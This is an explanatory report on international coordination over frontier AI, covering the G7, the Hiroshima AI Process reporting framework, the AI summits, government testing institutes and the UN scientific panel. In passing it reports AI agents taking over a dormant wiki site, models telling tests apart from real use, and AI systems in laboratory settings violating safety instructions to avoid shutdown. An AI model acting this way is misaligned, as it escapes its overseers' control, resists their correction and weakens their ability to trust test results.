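# International coordination on frontier AI: the G7, China and non-state actors

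## Frontier models, the G7 and what states could agree on

Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on how to handle the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. They have done so in the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part), in wider bodies such as the G20 and the United Nations, and in talks between the United States and China. Most of their agreements so far are voluntary. Non-state actors (developers, scientists, evaluators and campaign groups) also affect the outcome, since private companies build the models and often know more about them than any government does.

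A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so the term is awkward to write into an agreement. A rule about "the frontier" stops covering last year's model even if that model is still dangerous. If the rule instead sets a fixed level of ability, it applies to more developers every year.

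Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, points out that users can also remove such a model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring it.

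### Why one country's release affects others

The Paris call, which six governments and ten AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, says that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Harm could cross a border in at least four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

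Cyber attacks are the best-documented risk. The same browsers and operating systems run everywhere, so a flaw that a model finds in one copy can be used against millions of others. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a case from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Attacks on actual victims are harder to attribute to AI. *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (Jiji Press, 2026) mentions AI misuse as one suspected factor in a sharp rise in computer break-ins at Japanese companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, thought the speed and nature of a recent attack on the UK's benefits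 ministry pointed to AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work.

The evidence on biological misuse mostly shows that developers cannot rule it out. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Bengio and colleagues also found it hard to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back. But an outbreak would spread beyond the country whose company released the model. The G7's digital ministers took the threat seriously enough in May 2026 to name chemical and biological capabilities alongside cyber attacks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*.

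Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for it. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world could be approaching a point where AI development involves little or no human work, and where AI improves itself in ways people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. There is no reason to expect a system outside its developers' control to stay in the country where it was built.

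The last route is shared infrastructure. Banks in different countries deal with each other constantly and depend on much of the same technology. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, the G7 leaders called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about frontier models, as MLex reported in *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). Dependence also means that withholding a model affects other countries. Days before the summit, President Trump had told the American developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, which left allies asking how they would defend their own networks. The Straits Times covered the dispute in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

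### Who builds frontier models

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI's capability index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The estimated gap between American and Chinese models narrowed and then widened again in 2026. In July the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months. It attributed the change to tighter American control over who can rent advanced chips and better defences against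 distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks earlier, which lowered the Chinese models' standing somewhat, so part of their drop may be due to the new method.

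China leads in open-weight models. Researchers at Stanford University found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on a Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The best open-weight models from any country have lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If that holds, a rule that binds only the leading American companies would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

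Nearly everything that the other six G7 members want to discuss about frontier AI is in the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a UN scientific panel, which put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at about 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10%. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but neither company builds the most capable models.

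### How the G7 works

The G7 grew out of a meeting of six governments at Rambouillet, France, in 1975, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977. Russia took part from 1998 until 2014. The group has no treaty or permanent secretariat and works by consensus, as the Government of Canada explains in *Canada and the G7*. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) states that the group has "no legal existence".

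The G7 has a rotating presidency, which changes each January in the order France, United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. The presiding government sets the year's priorities, decides which ministers will meet, invites guests and supplies the staff. It may also call an emergency meeting, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That power could matter if a dangerous model appeared without warning. France, which presides in 2026, set up seven ministerial tracks (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs) and almost 60 working groups. Senior negotiators known as sherpas prepare the summits, according to the German development ministry's *What is the G7 and how does it operate?*. Outside bodies for business, labour, science and civil society submit non-binding recommendations.

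Frontier AI fits this structure badly because it belongs to the digital, finance and foreign affairs tracks at once. The digital ministers counted four existing channels that deal with some part of it.

The G7 works by consensus, so any member can block a joint text. France spent September and October 2026 seeking a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The French digital minister told her country's Senate that the United States was not ready to join the other six in a statement, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which cited Politico Europe. France therefore issued a chair's statement, a summary by the presiding country that commits no other member. A declaration adopted by all members carries more weight, and the foreign ministers issued one three weeks later. The Foreign, Commonwealth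 & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) opens with the names of all seven states and the EU. It includes a passage on advanced AI models and their use in cyber attacks and crime, as the Turkish news site Haberler reported in *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*. All seven states therefore agreed on a description of the danger, but not on a body to deal with it. The presidency, which controls the agenda, passes to the United States in January 2027.

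Even a unanimous G7 declaration is not legally binding. Each government has to implement it at home, and no court or inspector checks that it does. The group can still start lasting institutions. The French Foreign Ministry credits it with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering.

### The G20, the OECD and the UN

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and heads of government began attending during the financial crisis of 2008. The African Union joined in 2023. Like the G7, the G20 has no permanent secretariat, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a treaty organisation with a large staff in Paris, and it does much of the G7's technical work on AI.

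| Forum | Members | Is China a member? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | No | None |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Yes | None |
| OECD | About 40 mostly wealthy states, including all of the G7 | No | Can adopt decisions that bind its members; its AI principles are only a recommendation |
| UN | 193 states | Yes, with a veto in the Security Council | General Assembly resolutions mostly recommend; Security Council decisions can bind all members |

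Forums that exclude China reach agreement more easily but cover less of the problem. The Security Council is the only one of the four forums that includes China and can impose a duty on every state, but China and the United States each hold a veto there. None of the four can bind China or the United States, the two countries that matter most, against its will, so any agreement that covers both has to be one they both want.

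### Six kinds of agreement

States could agree to the following options, listed roughly in order of how much freedom a government or its companies would give up.

1. Shared information. In October 2026, 31 organisations had their answers on public view under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code for developers, up from 19 in the first round in 2025, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.
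2. Common tests. The signatories of the Paris call committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.
3. Incident warnings. G7 digital ministers discussed in October how to report cyber attacks involving advanced AI quickly to one another, Jiji Press reported.
4. Conditions on release. A US order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues stress that the order rules out any compulsory licence; an international agreement of this kind would make some such step a requirement in every member state.
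5. Rules on access. The "trusted partners" scheme, which G7 leaders discussed at Évian, would let selected countries or companies use restricted American models.
6. Limits on development. Communist members of Japan's parliament asked their government to urge other states to pause or ban work on the most advanced AI. The G7 has not taken up the idea, as 春夏冬 observed.

The order is rough because each step requires larger concessions from some states than from others. Endorsing a limit on development is a small concession for a country with no frontier developer but a large one for the United States. Under access rules, the American government surrenders some discretion over its own companies' products, while its partners mainly gain. The steps also depend on each other. A condition on release requires a test whose result everyone accepts, and an incident warning requires a shared idea of what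 counts as an incident.

A country that limits development alone may lose its lead, a risk that milder steps mostly avoid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their companies only by as much as those companies are ahead of China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research centre GovAI, tested that argument by asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. No one had a clear answer. Qian thinks that Chinese models are reliably months behind, that a shortage of advanced chips keeps them there, and that American anxiety about the race no longer reflects the measured gap. If so, a bigger lead will not by itself make a limit acceptable.

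### Four questions for every case

Agreements with similar titles can differ greatly in who joins, what members promise, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

The first has to cover companies as well as states. Canada and France were the only G7 governments on the Paris call's list of 9 November, and neither the United States nor China had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had signed, so the call included some American frontier developers but not their government. Google, Meta and every Chinese developer were missing from the list.

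Whether outsiders can check a promise usually depends on its verb. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and an outsider can see whether they do. In October, the G7 digital ministers were "able to consider" several ways of coordinating better, in the wording that 春夏冬 took from the Japanese government's translation. That wording doesn't commit them to any action that an outsider could check.

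The developer, a government or an independent evaluator may do the checking. Methods for checking across borders are a separate subject. Bengio and colleagues identified two obstacles for any checker. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed even when everyone involved is honest.

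The G7 and the G20 can do little more than embarrass whoever breaches an agreement. A government can use its own laws to fine a company or close off a market, but a penalty for releasing an open-weight model comes after the weights are out and cannot bring them back. A condition on releasing such a model can therefore only work before the release.

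## The Hiroshima AI Process: a voluntary code with public reports

In May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to hold joint discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. This led to the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 published a code of conduct for developers that October, and its digital ministers endorsed the full package on 1 December 2023, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The package contains 11 guiding principles for developers and the code, which turns them into more specific actions, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

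### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It calls on developers to:

1. Test for risks before and after release, using outside experts as well as their own staff, and reduce the risks they find.
2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once a system is in use.
3. Publish a report on each significant new release, including its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
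4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt policies for managing risk, and disclose them.
6. Protect their systems, including model weights, against intruders and disloyal staff.
7. Mark AI-generated content, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research on safety and security.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
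10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action is the most detailed. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Burnham's warning about self-improving AI makes that last item look far-sighted. But the code only asks developers to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". It sets no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to define such levels for themselves. The preamble says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it doesn't define "substantial",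 so each developer has to decide what counts.

The fourth action matters most to other governments, but it is just as loosely specified. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an office to receive the report.

The G7 wrote the code as a stopgap while governments worked on more lasting rules. Each country may apply it in its own way. This made it easier for the United States and the EU, which was then finishing a binding AI law, to accept the same text.

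### How the reporting works

In the code, the G7 promised tools for monitoring whether developers follow it. The G7's digital ministers took up that promise in their Trento Declaration in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, and the G7 asked the OECD to design a system. The OECD tested a draft in the summer of 2024 and opened the reporting framework in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

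To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, in a member state of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body now tied to the OECD), or in a state that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. It fills in a questionnaire, the first version of which had seven sections and 39 questions, most of them asking for a written answer. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* includes questions on how an organisation tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development, whether it uses outside experts, how it limits access to unreleased weights and how it shares information about incidents.

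The code refers to biological weapons, cyber attacks and self-copying models, but no question in the first version mentioned any of them. The first version also had no question about whether a company had ever delayed or cancelled a release because of a test result.

The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the report in full, and the organisation is supposed to file a new one at least every 12 months. An organisation that files late, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own report can lose its place on the OECD's web page. There is no other penalty, and a listing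 does not certify that the organisation follows the code.

The G7 also relies on the OECD to analyse the reports as a group and co-host meetings of the process's supporters. The G7 digital ministers cited an OECD paper on the benefits of open AI in their declaration of 29 May 2026, along with a tool, developed jointly with the OECD, that helps small firms judge whether they are ready to use AI (G7, 2026). When the ministers discussed frontier models in October 2026, 春夏冬 reported that the OECD was the only international organisation in the meeting. The ministers listed the reporting framework among the existing work they could build on.

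The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. It kept the seven sections but replaced the purely written format with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations using AI systems built by others) now focus on the questions relevant to them. The new version also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD (2026) says the main purpose of the update was to attract smaller organisations. None of the announced changes adds a check on whether the answers are true.

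### Who has reported

Several figures for participation are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | April 2025 | Organisations with published reports in the first round |
| 25 | December 2025 | All organisations that reported under the first version |
| 56 | May 2026 | Organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0 |
| 31 | 2 October 2026 | Organisations with published version 2.0 reports |
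| 35 | 30 November 2026 | The same, after four more reports |
| 69 countries and the EU | August 2026 | Members of the Friends Group, which is for governments |

The figure of 56 has caused some confusion. Tunisie Focus, citing Le Monde, reported that 56 new companies, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon, had joined the process at the G7 ministers' meeting in May. According to the OECD, these organisations had only pledged to complete a report. Many were not new either. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had all reported in 2025. Companies' own announcements added to the confusion. The Canadian software company OpenText (2026) announced on 29 May that it had joined the framework that day, but its report appeared four months later.

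By the end of November, only about 20 of the 56 organisations on the list of pledges had a version 2.0 report on the OECD's public list. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. The other reports came from organisations that had not been on the list of pledges, including Anthropic. So 31 is the better measure of participation in October, because most of the 56 had not yet acted on their pledges.

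Even the total of 31 is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Meta and xAI, two large American developers, have not reported in either round. France had no reporting organisations in the first round but nine of the 31 in October, during its own presidency, which suggests that a government can recruit companies if it tries. Britain and Italy have had none in either round. By the end of November, nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had filed nothing for more than a year, despite the 12-month rule, but their old reports were still on the list.

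The Friends Group is a separate body for governments, launched in May 2024. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) says its members support "the spirit" of the process, and its action plan for 2026 consists of voluntary workshops, training courses and exchanges of experience. Member governments do not have to answer a questionnaire or make promises on behalf of their companies. The group has grown quickly, from 57 countries and one region in late 2025, and has extended the process well beyond the G7. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) records only 34 delegations at the Tokyo meeting in March, when the group had 66 members. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, and Japan was the only G7 state among them. A parallel Partners Community of companies and other organisations had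 52 members by October.

### What an outsider can learn from a report

TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that provides IT and customer services, filed its report in May 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that it marked several sections as not applicable, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems. This answer is surprising because the OECD defines an advanced AI system very broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. The OECD does not check the answer, so a potential client learns how the company sees its own role but not whether the company is right.

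Companies that build large models had a lot to report, but often left the details in other documents. Some wrote at length about their governance but relied on policies and test reports they had already published, and were vague about how those policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. Readers can learn which policies exist and where to find them, but it is much harder to learn whether staff follow them. A company can also change a linked page after filing its report.

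Bogen and colleagues examined all 24 reports available in late 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI or study it, and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined those with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models, so even two careful reports might not be comparable. Most reports did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned or was trying out. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show how well the tests worked. The researchers partly blamed the questionnaire, since a question in the form "Does your organization do X?" invites little more than a yes.

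The OECD (2025) was more favourable in its own analysis of the first 20 reports. It found many organisations developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The analysis relied on the companies' own accounts, so it is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of what they do.

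A case from 2026 illustrates the difference. In the spring, AI agents from OpenAI, which had reported in the first round, took over a dormant German wiki site. Reuters found in September that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company replied that the episode was not a security incident. The code never defines an incident, so the decision not to disclose is hard to call a breach. A yearly report on a company's incident policy would probably not have revealed the episode. OpenAI has since begun publishing reports on unexpected model behaviour under its own framework.

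### Is a voluntary framework worth having?

Reporting is voluntary, so a developer with poor practices can stay out. Nobody audits the answers, and the worst penalty is removal from a web page. Participants also have reasons to resist anything stricter. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and then consulted stakeholders, and they met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports.

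One of the three main arguments made by the framework's supporters is that it produces comparable information. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said that letting many kinds of organisation share their practices would help the adoption of AI, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Comparability was the first round's weak point. Multiple-choice answers should improve it, though a ticked box can conceal as much as a vague paragraph. Bogen and colleagues had recommended quantitative measures as well. They also found that companies benefited internally from the exercise, using it to clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies, but this is of little use to a government worried about a particular model.

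The argument about speed is stronger. The OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0 in mid-March 2026 and launched the finished version ten weeks later, faster than any treaty could change. The revision aimed mainly at wider participation, though its new questions could have covered the dangers that most worried governments in 2026.

Another argument for the framework is that every G7 member accepts it. In May 2026 all of them, including the United States, commended it as a "key multi-stakeholder platform". The framework requires nothing of governments and lets each company choose how much to reveal, which is probably why it kept the American support that a joint statement on frontier AI failed to win in October. The French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026) calls the process the main multilateral mechanism for governing AI. That description is defensible, mostly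 because there are few strong alternatives.

On this evidence, the framework works as a public collection of company policies. It is too slow to serve as a warning about a dangerous model, and it relies too heavily on companies' own accounts to show whether they keep their promises.

### China's absence

No Chinese organisation has reported in either round. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists no Chinese company among the partners. The Chinese government was not a founding member of the Friends Group, and the Japanese account of the March 2026 meeting mentions Brazil as an observer but not China.

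No Chinese company has reported, largely because of the eligibility rules. When the framework opened, China was not in the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI and did not adhere to the OECD's principles, so developers based there could not report. India is also outside the OECD, but it belongs to the partnership, and the Indian IT company Infosys has reported twice.

This leaves out the companies whose open-weight models are the most widely adapted in the world. Any organisation can endorse the code itself, so a Chinese developer could adopt all 11 actions. However, the OECD could not publish the developer's report alongside the others unless China joined one of the three groups or the OECD changed its rules.

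## The AI summits and the United Nations

China is not a member of the G7, and no Chinese company participates in the Hiroshima reporting framework. But China attended all four AI summits that governments have held since 2023, and it votes in the UN General Assembly.

### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States and the UK were among the 28 countries that, along with the EU, backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on the risks, and to support a network of scientific research, but no country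 took on a duty to test models or report accidents.

On 2 November, a smaller group went further and backed a role for governments in testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. China was not in the group, so the practical work on testing began without it.

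South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risk", the point at which a model would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. Their examples of such risk were help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight.

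China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). It is unclear why. Brazil and Ireland, which had backed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the list of ministers at the head of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The law firm Freshfields noted at the time that the signatories aimed to have their proposals ready before the next summit. This was the most specific promise governments made at any of the four summits, but they missed the deadline, and the Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds.

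France, which hosted that summit with India as co-chair, widened the subject to jobs, energy use and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement. On frontier safety, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

The United States and the UK refused to sign the summit statement, for different reasons. The British government thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. A stronger passage on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would not have addressed Vance's objection to excessive regulation.

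China, the United States and the UK all backed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, the first summit text since Bletchley that all three had supported. By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Some sources give lower figures because several countries joined after the summit closed.

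The AI Impact Summit's declaration (2026) contained very little to object to, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The declaration is organised under seven "chakras", or pillars, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never the word "risk". The signatories "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses and several other projects. The item closest to frontier safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing tools and good practice whose use is voluntary.

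Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still endorsed the declaration, presumably because Kratsios did not consider it a form of governance.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit and four more joined later, were more demanding than any of the governments' texts. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to define the level of risk that the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

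That last promise makes release conditional, which the Hiroshima code does not. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. In the leaders' declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published, governments only "note" the commitments, without taking responsibility for the result.

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Several published theirs only in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI released a draft by the deadline, missed its own date for the final version and published it in August 2025.

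The other eight included Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). Zhipu later released GLM 5.3, the open-weight model from the Firefox case. A firm threshold for cyber capabilities would have mattered most for a release like that.

Publishing a framework is the easy part of the promise. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), a panel of 40 experts observed that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their own thresholds, so the frameworks have some effect. But the panel found no standard evaluation method behind the thresholds and no outside verification. Companies can also change the thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. This is understandable for a company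 in a race, but it means that one careless developer can weaken the commitments of the others.

Developers made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026). The commitments concern anonymised data on how people use AI and better testing in more languages, and neither would stop the release of a dangerous model.

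### The network of government institutes

Shared thresholds would need tests whose results several governments trust, and a network of government institutes has been working on such tests since 2024. The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul also agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced at the summit that the institutes would meet in San Francisco, according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. The network began work there that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

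The institutes compare testing methods, run joint exercises and exchange research. The network cannot approve a model or block its release.

In its first exercise, a small trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages and on whether it stuck to the facts in a document it had been given. Minor differences in how each institute set up the test changed the scores. For the second exercise, members tested two models in ten languages in time for the Paris summit. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers still had to check the automated grading. In mid-2025 the members turned to AI agents, testing for fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information. Much of what they learned was again about method, for example that the number of attempts an agent gets can change the result.

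These findings are modest but useful. If two institutes can get different scores from the same model, two governments could disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold, even if both had full access and acted in good faith. The exercises do not prove that the network could quickly examine an unreleased model. The first two used models whose weights anyone could download.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The original name referred to "AI Safety Institutes", but the British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name describes the work accurately and is probably easier for the Trump administration to support.

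China was not a founding member of the network and had not joined by the time it was renamed. Mandarin was one of the ten languages in the second exercise, but no Chinese institute took part. For now, the network can test Chinese open-weight models because anyone can download them, but it has no agreed way to discuss the results with the Chinese government.

### Two scientific reviews

Chinese and Western scientists work together to review the evidence. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a "State of the Science" report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat.

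Backing of this kind does not mean that a government accepts the findings. Even so, the United States did not nominate a representative for the second full edition, after being one of 30 countries to do so for the first in January 2025. China nominated one both times.

The UN's review has a broader membership and a more formal basis. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. UN staff are not eligible. The panel publishes one main report a year, which may not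 prescribe policy. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications before Secretary-General Guterres put forward a single list, as he described in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The American position had hardened by the time the list reached the Assembly in February 2026. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine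 because of the Russian member's reported links to a state-owned bank. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did China and Russia.

Supporters wanted different things from the panel. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". The British delegate urged its members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

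The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 is blunter than anything governments have signed since Bletchley. The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves. The members endorsed the report as a broad consensus, so individual members may disagree with particular points.

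The two reviews overlap a good deal. Bengio leads both, sharing the UN role with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel's advantage is that developing countries helped to choose it and can send it questions through the Assembly. But according to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

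The panel presented its report on 6 July 2026, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 outside organisations also took part, as CADE reported in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

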